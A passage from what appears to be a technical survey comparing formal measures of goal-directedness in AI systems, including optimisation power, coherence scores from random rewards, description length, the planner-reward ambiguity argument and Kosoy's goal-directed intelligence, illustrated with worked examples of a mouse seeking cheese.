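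A more important limit here is that a high MEG score in ordinary use doesn't show that the same function would still predict the system's behaviour when people try to override it, which may be a new situation for the system. Clark assumes this stability, by limiting the argument to systems that hold their goals as settled, rather than deriving it from MEG.

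## Counting how rarely a policy would do as well by chance

MEG gives little credit for success at a goal when many policies succeed at it. An older measure consists of nothing but this kind of count. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by how much a system prefers them and asks what fraction are at least as good as the one it achieved. *Optimisation power* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction:

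OP(x) = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as x / number of all outcomes)

For example, ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible arrangements. If a system's goal is to have as many on as possible and it gets all ten on, only one arrangement in 1,024 is as good, so its optimisation power is 10 bits. If it gets nine on, eleven arrangements are at least as good, and it scores 6.5 bits.

These figures count every arrangement equally. If each switch would be on 90% of the time when left alone, all ten would be on 35% of the time, and that outcome scores only 1.5 bits. If the modeller distinguishes outcomes only by how many switches are on, and counts those outcomes equally, there are eleven of them, and having all ten on scores 3.5 bits.

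It isn't always clear which probabilities to use. *Meaning and Agency*, an essay quoted in a comment on the post *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict the turns, but you expect to arrive, so by your actual beliefs the arrival scores almost nothing. To get a high score, you have to imagine the friend turning at random, which means first deciding that the friend is the agent. The essay concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding one.

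The score depends just as much on how outcomes are ranked. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could know that a random-looking string of 30 coin flips isn't exactly what some mind wanted. If the observer can choose the ranking after seeing the flips, any string can be ranked first and score 30 bits, which is the triviality problem again. He answers that supposing a goal must shorten the description of what happens, even after including the bits needed to state the goal. Stating which of the 2³⁰ strings the mind wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the flips directly, so supposing that goal doesn't shorten the description.

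Even with the right ranking, a high score isn't necessarily evidence of an optimiser. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compares the score to a p-value, since it gives the probability of doing at least this well by chance but not the probability of doing so if an optimiser were at work. If any optimiser in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that none was at work.

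The measure also counts luck. A mouse that flips a coin gets 1 bit when it finds the cheese and 0 when it doesn't, averaging half a bit, while its MEG is zero. And because the formula uses only the order of outcomes, it can give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. *Optimisation Measures* gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that always gets 3 averages 0.58 bits, while one that gets 0 or 4 with equal probability averages 0.79 bits, although its expected utility is only 2.

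### From outcomes to policies

Yudkowsky suggests a version for plans, which avoids both problems. If the utility function and the consequences of each plan are known, one can ask what fraction of all plans have an expected utility at least as high as the chosen one's. (Vanessa Kosoy describes her own measure, goal-directed intelligence, as a generalisation of optimisation power.)

The mouse has four deterministic policies. Only one always gets the cheese, so that policy scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Three do at least as well as always going left, so always going left scores log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits. All four do at least as well as always fleeing the cheese, so that policy scores 0.

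The measure also needs a baseline distribution over policies. If the modeller also counts policies that randomise, and treats every pair of success probabilities on the left and right as equally likely, 8% of policies do at least as well as the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, so that mouse scores 3.6 bits. The perfect mouse then has an infinite score, because the share of policies that always succeed is zero. MEG avoids this because it compares probabilities of moves instead of counting policies.

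### Sampling goals at random

Counting policies this way still requires a known goal. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, remove that requirement by drawing goals at random. They compare two ways to produce a policy. The first picks an action at random for each state. The second draws a random reward function and then picks one of the policies that are optimal for it. Their score, which they call *coherence*, is

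G(π) = P(π | optimal for a random reward) / P(π | random actions)

A score above 1 means that random goals produce the policy more often than random choice does.

Take a mouse that lives in two rooms and can stay or move at each step. Each of the four possible steps (staying in A, staying in B, and moving either way) gets a random reward, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the mouse maximises its average reward in the long run. The results are as follows:

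| Policy | Share of random policies | Share of optimal policies for random rewards | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in room A | 25% | 35% | 1.42 |
| Settle in room B | 25% | 35% | 1.42 |
| Keep moving between rooms | 25% | 29% | 1.17 |
| Stay in whichever room it starts in | 25% | 0% | 0 |

The last policy scores zero because one room almost always pays better than the other, and a mouse in the worse room should leave.

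Which policies score highly depends on how the rewards are drawn. In the earlier example, the mouse makes a single move towards or away from the cheese. If each move in each situation gets its own random reward, all four policies are equally common, so they all score 1. If the rewards depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, always getting it and always fleeing it score 2, while always going left scores 0. Choosing what the rewards may depend on plays the same role as choosing the target variables in MEG.

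This score rewards policies that are optimal for many goals, whereas MEG gives more credit when few policies do well at one goal. But this score also gives a policy less credit for a goal when other policies are optimal for it too, because the sampling procedure picks only one of the optimal policies for each reward function. A constant reward, for which every policy is optimal, therefore raises no policy's score above 1.

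MEG and the coherence score do differ on unusual goals. A mouse that stays in whichever room it starts in may want to rest. If it gets a reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving, and later rewards don't count for more than earlier ones, that policy is the only optimal one, and MEG toward this goal is at its maximum. The coherence score is still zero, because a random draw almost never gives the two rooms exactly equal value. A high coherence score therefore means that a policy looks typical of reward maximisers in its environment, which isn't quite the same as having a goal. The score also doesn't identify the goal.

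### What the classifiers see

The score is hard to compute directly. With ten states and four actions there are about a million deterministic policies, and a tiny change in the rewards can change which one is optimal. Xu, Ngo and Soto instead generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to tell them apart. By Bayes' theorem, if the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a random reward, then

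G(π) = p / (1 − p)

so a policy that it considers 80% likely to have come from a reward scores 4.

They also draw *sparse* rewards, which are nonzero at only some of the steps. They do this to favour simple goals, since a reward function is quicker to specify if most of its entries are zero. Xu and Rivera build on this idea and define goal-directedness as being near-optimal for many sparse reward functions. They propose comparing optimal policies for random rewards with random policies, optimal policies for sparse rewards with random policies, and optimal policies for sparse rewards with optimal policies for dense ones.

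Later readers have disagreed with the paper, or at least with most of it, about what the classifier takes as input. Rajcic and Søgaard describe Xu and Rivera as training classifiers on model activations, and treat the approach as mechanistic. That is true of only one of the three experiments:

| Experiment | What the classifier sees |
|---|---|
| Small random MDPs | The policy and the map of the environment, or hand-made features of them |
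| Taxi, a simple driving game | The policy's action in each state |
| Language model | Activations from the fine-tuned model |

The definition uses only the policy, so it is behavioural. Xu and Rivera are partly responsible for the confusion, because they say both that their method focuses on the internals of a policy and that their definition is agnostic about an agent's internal structure.

### What they separate

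For the first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions. Taking a given action in a given state always led to the same next state, and every state had at least one action that left it unchanged. They computed an optimal policy for half of the environments and gave the other half random policies. The hand-made features included how many states the policy stayed in forever, how many other states it could reach from those it visited, and how long it took to enter a loop.

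Staying put was the most informative feature. Policies that stayed put in more states were more likely to be random, as in the two-room example, while policies that passed through states with more exits were more likely to be optimal for some reward. Xu and Rivera connect this with earlier work showing that optimal policies tend to keep more options available. They report the accuracies only in charts, but say that combining features raised accuracy by at most about 4 percentage points, and that a neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler classifier.

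The result depends on the structure of the environment. When the researchers made the transitions random and drew 10,000 reward functions, no policy was optimal for more than three of them, and sparser rewards made no difference. In such an environment, policies that are optimal for some reward function look much like random ones, so the score does little to distinguish them.

More seriously for the definition, the classifiers couldn't separate sparse from dense rewards in these small environments. The first experiment therefore supports a difference between optimal and random policies, but not the idea that sparsity matters. This may be partly because the sparse rewards weren't very sparse. The number of rewarded steps was drawn uniformly between one and all of them, so on average about half had a reward.

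The second experiment used Taxi, in which a taxi has to pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards in 1% of the 500 states and 50 on rewards in every state. The classifier could tell these apart, with a test loss below 0.2, where guessing at even odds gives 0.69. (The researchers withheld the agents' estimates of the value of each action, because sparse training made those numbers much smaller and would have given the answer away.)

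They then tried the classifiers on agents trained to deliver taxi passengers. These agents have a very clear goal, but the classifiers rated them as strongly dense. Xu and Rivera suggest that this is because a taxi can earn the delivery reward only once, while an agent with random sparse rewards can loop and collect them repeatedly. In an earlier post on the project, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, the sparse rewards were only on states that end an episode. The classifiers in that post rated taxi agents as sparse if they had trained for fewer than about 10,000 episodes. The rating of taxi agents therefore depended on where the researchers put the random rewards.

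The classifiers did worse on another test. The researchers changed 70 to 80 of a taxi agent's actions so that it got stuck in loops, which should have lowered its rating, but the rating hardly changed. It also stayed the same when they swapped actions in a way that preserved only where the taxi stayed put. They conclude that the classifiers were probably detecting how often a policy stays where it is. The earlier post had concluded that its classifiers were identifying "the right thing", but the paper calls the Taxi generalisation tests inconclusive, which seems to me an accurate description of the evidence.

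 The loops should have been easy to catch, and the classifiers missed them.

### The language model experiment

In the third experiment, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on school mathematics problems. The training loss covered every token in the dense version, but only one or ten randomly chosen tokens in the sparse versions. They trained a classifier on the activations of these models and tested it on models fine-tuned on a different set of mathematics problems.

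As expected, the classifier rated one-token training the most sparse, followed by ten-token training and then dense training. Xu and Rivera report over 70% accuracy for the dense loss. The classifier also labelled a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, as sparse with about 66% accuracy. Xu and Rivera call this result tentative and warn that the classifier may have learned quirks of their fine-tuning process.

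A deeper problem with treating this as a test of goal-directedness is that both kinds of training push the model towards the same predictions. The average loss on a randomly chosen token is the same as the average loss over all the tokens, apart from differences in how texts of different lengths are weighted. Sparse training differs in giving less information per step. The classifier may well detect a real difference between the models, but that difference is in how noisy their training was, not in what they were trained to achieve.

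### Whether sparse rewards mark goals

A dense reward can express a valid goal. A thermostat meant to keep a room at 20 degrees might lose a point for every degree of error, which gives almost every temperature a different reward, but the goal takes one short sentence to state. The ordinary Taxi reward is technically dense too, because the taxi loses a point for nearly every step.

The same goal can also have both kinds of reward. Suppose a mouse has a fixed number of moves and gets 1 point if it ends on the cheese. A second reward also gives it a point for each step closer to the cheese and subtracts one for each step away. The total of these extra points depends only on where the mouse starts and ends, so the best routes under both rewards are exactly those that end on the cheese, even though the second gives or subtracts points on nearly every step. A classifier that sees only an optimal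 policy can't tell which of the two rewards produced it.

Even with a sparse reward, an optimal policy may not look like it is pursuing a goal. If the only reward in the two-room example is a penalty for moving from A to B, it is optimal for the mouse to stay wherever it starts. That policy scored zero with dense rewards, so sparse rewards can make an idle policy score higher.

Sparse sampling can change which rewards are likely to be drawn. Most dense rewards drawn at random are unrelated numbers, and goals like the thermostat's hardly ever come up among them. A random sparse reward is more likely to single out a few places worth reaching. Xu and Rivera present sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity, and suggest that some notion of compressibility could replace sparsity. That would handle the thermostat better, since its rewards are dense but follow a short rule.

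## Description length as a test for goals

Michele Campolo had already proposed compressibility as a sign of goals in *Goals and short descriptions* (2020). Suppose an agent can face n situations and has k actions in each. A lookup table that gives one action for every situation takes n log₂ k bits, which comes to 20,000 bits for a maze of 100 by 100 squares with four moves. A program that finds the exit on the map and plans the shortest route there might take 2,000 bits. (The map itself is free, because Campolo measures how long a policy's description is given the data about its environment.)

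Very few policies have such a short description. Fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ programs are 2,000 bits or shorter, and each describes at most one policy, while there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. A table filled in at random therefore has less than one chance in 2¹⁷⁹⁹⁹ of having a description this short.

The saving depends on the size of the environment. In a maze of 225 squares, the table takes 450 bits, so it is shorter than the program. Above 1,000 squares the program is shorter, and the saving grows with the maze because the same program works in any maze, while the table needs two more bits for every new square. A goal saves nothing if it gives each square its own unrelated value, since listing the values takes about as much space as the table.

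Description length doesn't include running time. A commenter on the post imagines a chess program with a 100-byte rule for recognising checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network that takes up a billion bytes. The network's description length is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program can contain the training code instead of the network and spend a year training the network before making a move.

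One objection, from a reply to the post drafted for an AI alignment newsletter, is that "always choose action A" is also extremely short, yet nobody would call that policy goal-directed. Campolo agrees, because such an agent does nothing to ensure it can still perform A if something gets in the way. Another commenter suggests excluding goals that concern only the agent's own output, and Campolo accepts that this distinction is useful here. MEG makes a similar exclusion when it keeps actions out of the target variables. Another counterexample is a mouse that takes its turns from the digits of π, since its path looks random but can be produced by a short program.

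A short description is also weak evidence of how strongly a system pursues a goal. Campolo compares an agent that always takes the best option with one that picks at random from, for example, the best tenth of options. Their descriptions are almost equally long, although the second agent pursues the goal less strongly.

So a short description isn't sufficient for having a goal. It may still be necessary, at least in a large environment, but recording the system's mistakes also takes bits. Given the cheese's positions, a plain record of 1,000 moves by the 80% mouse takes 1,000 bits. An observer who knows that the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time can shorten the record to about 722 bits. This saves 278 bits, which is 1,000 times the mouse's MEG, since 0.19 nats is 0.28 bits. MEG is therefore the compression per move that a goal makes possible, not counting the bits needed to describe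 the goal.

### Comparing the policy with its goal

The agent that always chooses A suggests a stricter test. Its policy is simple, and so is any goal that explains it. One could instead require a complicated policy with a simple explanation, so that the policy's description is much longer than those of its goal and prior together. (The prior is what the agent believes about its environment before it acts.)

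This fails, because "the optimal policy for this goal and prior" is itself a description of the policy. Writing K for description length,

K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(prior) + c

where c is the length of a general planning program, including a rule for breaking ties. The constant doesn't depend on the goal or the environment. If the planner takes 1,500 bits, an optimal policy can exceed its goal and prior by at most 1,500 bits, whether the maze has a thousand squares or a billion.

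In chess, a program that searches every possible continuation plays perfectly and is hardly longer than the rules of the game, though in practice it would never finish choosing its first move. A mediocre human player's policy is far more complex, because a description of it must include that player's habits and blunders. The inequality applies only to optimal policies, so a flawed policy can exceed the bound, but then the excess measures its flaws. Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence corrects the comparison, in one version by counting computing time as well as length.

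### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

If a system's policy is flawed, an observer has to infer both the system's goal and how the policy falls short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, which includes all of the system's rationality, biases and limitations. They ask whether an observer who knows what the system would do in every situation can recover its planner and reward by choosing the simplest pair that produces that policy.

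For the mouse that always goes to the cheese, at least five pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What this implies about the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best move | Getting the cheese | It wants cheese and always gets it |
| Takes the worst move | Missing the cheese | It wants to avoid cheese and always fails |
| Ignores the reward and does what this mouse does | Zero for everything | It wants nothing |
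| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what this mouse does | It wants to act exactly as it does |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what this mouse does | It wants to act otherwise and always fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate, and prove that they are always among the simplest. Take the shortest description of any pair that produces the policy. Running that planner on that reward gives the policy, and a few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each is therefore longer than the shortest pair by at most a small constant. (The constant depends on the programming language, and one can invent a language that makes it huge, but in ordinary languages the extra instructions are short.)

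A similar argument shows that simplicity can't determine the sign of the reward. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and lengthens the description by only a couple of minus signs. More observation doesn't help either, since the observer already knows everything the system would do.

This is a serious problem for any measure of the degree of goal-directedness that relies on simplicity alone. In the third row the mouse has no goal, and in the fourth the same mouse is a perfect optimiser, yet the two descriptions are about equally long.

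The proof does not show whether the reasonable pair, the one people would endorse, is about as short as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that for humans it is much longer, because a reasonable pair has to specify which decisions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment they cite, the irrelevant last digits of people's social security numbers changed what those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

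These arguments are suggestive at best. They show that the reasonable pair is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the reasonable pair could still be the shortest way to generate it. In that case the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer, because each has to contain the policy. Small differences matter if every extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, so 20 extra bits would make a degenerate pair about a million times less probable. It seems plausible that the reasonable pair is the shortest for a maze-solving program that someone built from a planner and a goal, but much less so for a human brain, which didn't evolve with such a neat division. Even where the reasonable pair is the shortest, the reversed pair would be only a couple of bits longer.

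### Assumptions that exclude the degenerate pairs

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann consider several alternatives:

- A charge for computing time leaves the planner that ignores its reward untouched, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself.
- A limit on the complexity of the reward allows the pair with zero reward, and a limit on the complexity of the planner allows the pairs that copy the policy into the reward.
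- A requirement that planner and reward be about equally complex excludes all three, but one can use one degenerate pair in half of the situations and another in the rest.

They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that observation alone can't supply, meaning assumptions about what a system is likely to want or what counts as rational. MEG makes strong ones, allowing only soft-optimal planners with one rationality parameter, β, for the whole policy, and only goals over the chosen target variables. It deliberately leaves the sign of β open, but a modeller could require it to be positive.

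Once the planner is fixed, far less ambiguity remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for soft-optimal agents in a known environment with a known discount factor, behaviour determines the reward up to a *potential*, a number attached to each state. At each step, the agent gains the next state's discounted potential and loses the present state's, so the potentials cancel along the way, like the extra points for steps towards the cheese in the earlier example. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how to remove this freedom by imposing one restriction on the reward in each state.

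But if we assume the wrong planner, we infer the wrong reward. Armstrong and Mindermann object that soft-optimal planners make random mistakes, while people make systematic ones. If a mouse looking for cheese misreads a sign and goes the wrong way every time, we will infer that it dislikes cheese if we model it as soft-optimal.

An observer can also learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites work that estimated people's driving skill by assuming they didn't want to hit obstacles, and other work that estimated people's rationality parameter from tasks with known rewards. The observer can then apply the planner to tasks where the reward is unknown, assuming people make the same kinds of mistakes there.

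Looking inside the system can also help. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds a pair of tens. Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls, which she might do either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If the procedure estimates that chance from Bob's confident manner and calls when it is *below* one half, she seems to want to lose. This inference works only if the observer has correctly identified which part of the procedure represents the chance of winning, and that is hard to do in a brain.

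### Maximising utility as shortening a description

Description length can also apply to the outcomes a system brings about. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) shows that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the expected length of the world's description in a particular code. An efficient code gives shorter strings to outcomes that are more probable under a model. If outcome x has probability P(x) under the model, the string for x is −log₂ P(x) bits long, ignoring rounding.

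Given any utility function U over finitely many outcomes, define a model by

P(x) = 2^U(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^U(x) over all outcomes

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − U(x), and averaging over what the system brings about gives

expected description length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since log₂ Z is a constant, whatever raises expected utility by 1 shortens the expected description by one bit.

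If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, Z is 2 + ½ = 2.5, and the model gives cheese a probability of 0.8. Getting the cheese then takes 0.32 bits to describe and missing it takes 2.32. The expected length also splits into the entropy of the outcome and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the extra bits that the code wastes because the real probabilities differ from the model's:

| Mouse | Expected utility | Expected length (bits) | Entropy of the outcome | Divergence from the model |
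|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gets the cheese | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Gets it 80% of the time | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 1.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Never gets it | −1 | 2.32 | 0 | 2.32 |

Wentworth describes a utility maximiser as trying to make the world look like the model. This interpretation does not always hold. In the table, the 80% mouse matches the model exactly, but the perfect mouse has the shorter expected description. The interpretation holds when the system can't change the entropy of the outcome, because it can then shorten the expected description only by reducing the divergence. Wentworth adds that the modeller can always keep the entropy constant by including more variables. For example, if an agent chooses between a coin flip and a die roll, the modeller can let both happen and let the agent choose only which result counts.

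The equivalence holds for every utility function, including one that rewards a system for whatever it does, so it can't separate systems with goals from systems without them. An outcome with a short description in this sense can also be complex. For example, someone who wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible can use a code that gives plain walls longer strings than it gives walls with many pigeonholes.

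*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the bits saved are really units of utility, which makes them a poor measure of how goal-directed a system is. The perfect mouse saves one bit compared with the coin-flipping mouse. If cheese is instead worth +2 and no cheese −2, the same mouse saves two bits, although its behaviour and preference haven't changed. MEG avoids this problem because β readjusts when the utilities change.

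A commenter on Wentworth's post raises a different difficulty with the example of a wall that has ten rows of ten holes, and ten heavy rocks to put in them. Filling the top row and filling the bottom row each pick out one of about 17 trillion arrangements, or 44 bits, but lifting the rocks to the top takes much more work. Wentworth replies that the work matters because the energy has other uses, so the description should include the rest of the world. The commenter isn't persuaded, because a charged battery has few possible states and the waste heat from using it has many, so an action that uses a lot of energy can increase the number of possible states overall.

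## Goal-directed intelligence as a gap in complexity

Vanessa Kosoy's measure is also based on how much more complicated behaviour is than its goal, but it uses the complexity of the simplest policy that does equally well. A mediocre chess player's habits and blunders don't raise the score, because a short program without them can win just as often.

In Kosoy's definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a prior ζ and a utility function U such that every policy π′ with at least as much expected utility as π satisfies

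C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀ ‖ ζ) + C(U) + g

C measures complexity in bits. ζ₀ is a universal prior, which gives weight to every environment a program can describe, and more to simpler ones. D is a divergence that measures how far the supposed prior ζ departs from ζ₀. So g is how many more bits it takes to do the job as well as π than to state the job. Since π is itself one of the policies that do as well as π, g can't exceed π's complexity. If no finite machine can match π, g is infinite, and Kosoy calls π perfectly goal-directed.

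### Charging for computation

If C were only description length, g could never exceed a constant, because "the optimal policy for this goal and prior" is a short description of an optimal policy. Kosoy's first remedy was to charge for computing too. She models a policy as a machine with a finite number of internal states. At each step a logic circuit takes in the latest observation, updates the state and picks an action, and a separate program writes out the circuit beforehand. This gives five costs:

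- the length of the program
- the size of the circuit, which stands for computing time per step
- the space the circuit needs, which is its depth or the logarithm of the number of internal states, whichever is larger
- the time the program takes to write the circuit
- the memory the program uses while doing so

For a trained system, the program's time and memory are the resources used in training, and the circuit's size and space are the resources needed to run the result. C is the weighted sum of these quantities and length. Kosoy suggests fixing the weight of length at 1 and allows some of the other weights to be zero.

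Running time enters the complexity as a logarithm. A brute-force search through all strings of n bits takes about 2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n, the same amount that writing the n-bit answer into the program would add. Without the logarithm, searching for a 40-bit answer would add about a trillion to the complexity, compared with 40 for writing the answer into the program.

Suppose a board game has short rules, but matching a certain champion's play takes a lot of computing. The table gives invented figures for the two least demanding ways to match the champion. Each doubling of time adds a penalty, but memory use does not.

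| | Length (bits) | Doublings of time to write the circuit | Doublings of circuit size | C at price 0 | C at price 1 | C at price 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search every continuation | 4,000 | 200 | 200 | 4,000 | 4,400 | 404,000 |
| Train a network, then play from it | 40,000 | 70 | 30 | 40,000 | 40,100 | 140,000 |
| Goal and prior | 3,000 | 10 | 10 | 3,000 | 3,020 | 23,000 |
| Gap for the cheaper player | | | | 1,000 | 1,380 | 117,000 |

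Search's 200 doublings count twice, because a program that writes out a huge circuit must also run for a long time. When computation is given no weight, the gap is just the length of a general planning program. As the weight on computation rises, the gap grows, because finding good moves takes far more computing than checking who has won. The least complex way to play also changes from search to training. In noughts and crosses, where perfect play is quick to find, a perfect player would have almost no gap beyond the length of the planner.

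Kosoy says that raising the penalties on computing can lower g by at most a constant. A policy that is very intelligent when the penalties are low should therefore still be very intelligent when they are high.

### Hiding the policy in the reward

A commenter on Kosoy's proposal raised the triviality problem. A program that rewards copying a given deterministic policy can consist of the policy's own code plus a short wrapper, so every such policy seems to maximise some reward that is barely more complex than the policy itself.

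Kosoy replied that a policy can score high only if it is much more complex than the reward, so the extra complexity from wrapping is the wrong thing to look at. The wrapped reward is about as complex as the policy. Since the policy matches its own performance, g for this reward is at most C(π) − C(U), or about zero.

The commenter still objected that any trick that compresses the reward would also compress the policy, since one can recover the policy from the reward, so the policy could never be much more complex. That is right for the wrapped reward, because it contains the policy and one can read off the correct action. But the rules of a board game don't contain the best moves, so a player has to search for them, and C counts that search toward the policy's complexity. A high g requires only one reward function with a large gap, so it doesn't matter that a contrived reward with no gap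 always exists.

The commenter also wondered whether the trick depends on the policy being deterministic, as it seems to in the work of Orseau and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues describe that method as modelling agents that usually take the best action and occasionally a random one. Under that model, a wrapped reward fits a deterministic policy perfectly, so only the reward's complexity can count against it.

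### Hiding the policy in the prior

An observer could also explain any behaviour by supposing strange beliefs. A mouse that always goes left might have ordinary goals but believe that every other move leads to electrocution. The divergence term is meant to prevent such explanations. It is infinite if the supposed prior gives zero probability to anything the universal prior allows, so the observer can't suppose that the mouse is certain about the electrocution.

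Unfortunately, a prior can be nearly certain of a contrived environment and still have a small divergence. If it gives that environment a weight of 1,023/1,024 and leaves the rest to the universal prior, its divergence is at most 10 bits, however complicated the environment is. Take a mouse that follows a long random list of left and right turns. Suppose the mouse is nearly certain that it will be fed for as long as it follows the list, and never again after one wrong turn. If each meal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, any policy that does as well must copy about the first 6,900 turns, which takes about 6,900 bits. "Get fed" is a short goal, so this aimless mouse has a g of several thousand bits.

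Kosoy wrote that nobody can cheat by encoding the policy in the prior, but her original formula allows it. Her later version fixes this by penalizing the complexity of the prior's description.

### The version without computing costs

Kosoy found that the definition works without accounting for computing resources, which had first seemed necessary. In this *unbounded* version, C becomes Kolmogorov complexity K, and ζ₀ becomes the *Solomonoff prior*, a mixture of all computable environments in which each extra bit of description roughly halves an environment's weight.

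The constant-overhead argument needs a program that computes the prior, so that the planner can use it. No program computes the Solomonoff prior exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop. But an observer's use of this prior adds nothing to the formula, since its divergence from itself is zero. The complexity gap between a policy and its goal can therefore be arbitrarily large. For a suitable goal, it is infinite for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under the Solomonoff prior.

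Real programs can only approximate the Solomonoff prior, and better approximations require more facts about which programs stop. Kosoy mentions that knowing some bits of *Chaitin's constant*, the probability that a random program stops, would help. Its first n bits determine which programs of up to n bits stop, and no program much shorter than n bits can produce them. An agent with these bits built in can plan better but takes more bits to describe.

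The score g can be unlimited only if the goal has an open-ended future. Kosoy notes that if utility depends on only a fixed number of steps, the optimal policy has a finite description, which limits g. So a game that must end within a fixed number of moves can't give an unlimited score in this version.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, restates the measure as the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM):

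g(π) = max over U and M of [ min over π′ of K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

M is a universal computer, and its Solomonoff prior serves as the agent's beliefs. The minimum is taken over the policies that do at least as well as π on U under those beliefs. K(U, M) is the complexity of the goal and the computer together. A computer that made the random list of turns look likely would need a description about as long as the list itself, so using it would not raise the aimless mouse's score.

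A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some very capable optimisers may score low. One example is a program that plans by brute force with an enormous but finite time limit. A short expression can specify the limit if it uses a very fast-growing function. If the planner takes 1,500 bits and the time limit 50, the program's score for its own goal is at most about 1,550 bits, even though the program may be extremely close to optimal. Kosoy agreed that this matters, and expects the unbounded version to be only a "toy model". A realistic version would have to penalise the use of computation.

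### Comparison with Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *universal intelligence* is the average reward that a policy earns across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximises this average. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) scores policies in the same general way, by multiplying a policy's value in each environment by that environment's probability and adding up the results.

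Kosoy objects that the result depends heavily on the reference computer, which determines which environments count as simple. One can design a computer on which the simplest environment sends the agent to an inescapable hell unless it always takes action A. If that environment has most of the weight, AIXI keeps taking action A, and this trivial policy gets the top score.

The trivial policy "always take action A" can't get a high g, because g is limited by a policy's own complexity and this policy is simple. Switching computers changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them, so Kosoy says that g changes by at most a constant. But this constant can be large. If the translator takes 10,000 bits, a 2,000-bit difference between two agents may disappear or reverse on another computer.

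Legg and Hutter's measure also uses a reward given by the environment, so an agent that skilfully pursues something else may score poorly. The measure g is instead the largest gap over all goals.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties of ADAM that Kosoy calls easy to check, but gives no written proofs of them. Most of the other claims are open:

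| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| A computable policy's g is at most its Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant | Follows from the definition, since the policy matches itself |
| The choice of reference computer changes g by at most a constant | Listed as easy to check |
| Computable policies exist with g as high as one likes | Listed as easy to check |
| AIXI has infinite g | Listed as easy to check, but it can't hold for every goal |
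| Random processes rarely produce high g | Conjecture |
| Policies exist at closely spaced levels of g | Open |
| Versions of g that use probabilities instead of a minimum agree with it up to a constant | Open |

The exception for AIXI is a goal that gives every outcome the same value. Any policy is then optimal, so a short program can do as well as AIXI.

The first property lets us intuitively read g as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The remaining bits may describe habits, mistakes or arbitrary choices.

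The conjecture about rarity matters because chance easily produces complexity. Kosoy expects that a long table of coin flips, though complex, is almost never agentic. She conjectures that a random process produces an average g no greater than roughly the complexity of the process. This fails for her original definition, because the aimless mouse's nearly random policy got a high score. The conjecture for ADAM doesn't have that problem, but it remains unproved.

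### Whether intelligent agents have definite goals

Kosoy also conjectured that agents with high g have well-defined beliefs and goals. In the formal version, if two different pairs of goal and prior both give an agent a very high g, then a policy that is optimal for one pair must do almost as well as possible on the other. Kosoy presents the conjecture as opposing Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences.

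A commenter objected that the conjecture wouldn't show that anyone can infer the utility function, since two different functions could have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that she aims to produce behaviour that serves the function, not necessarily to identify it. If the observed agent is already optimal, copying it is enough. The interesting case is an agent that does as well as its limited computing power allows, where the observer wants to use more computing power to do better at the same goal. In the same exchange, Kosoy said she thought her formal version of the conjecture was false, although another version might work.

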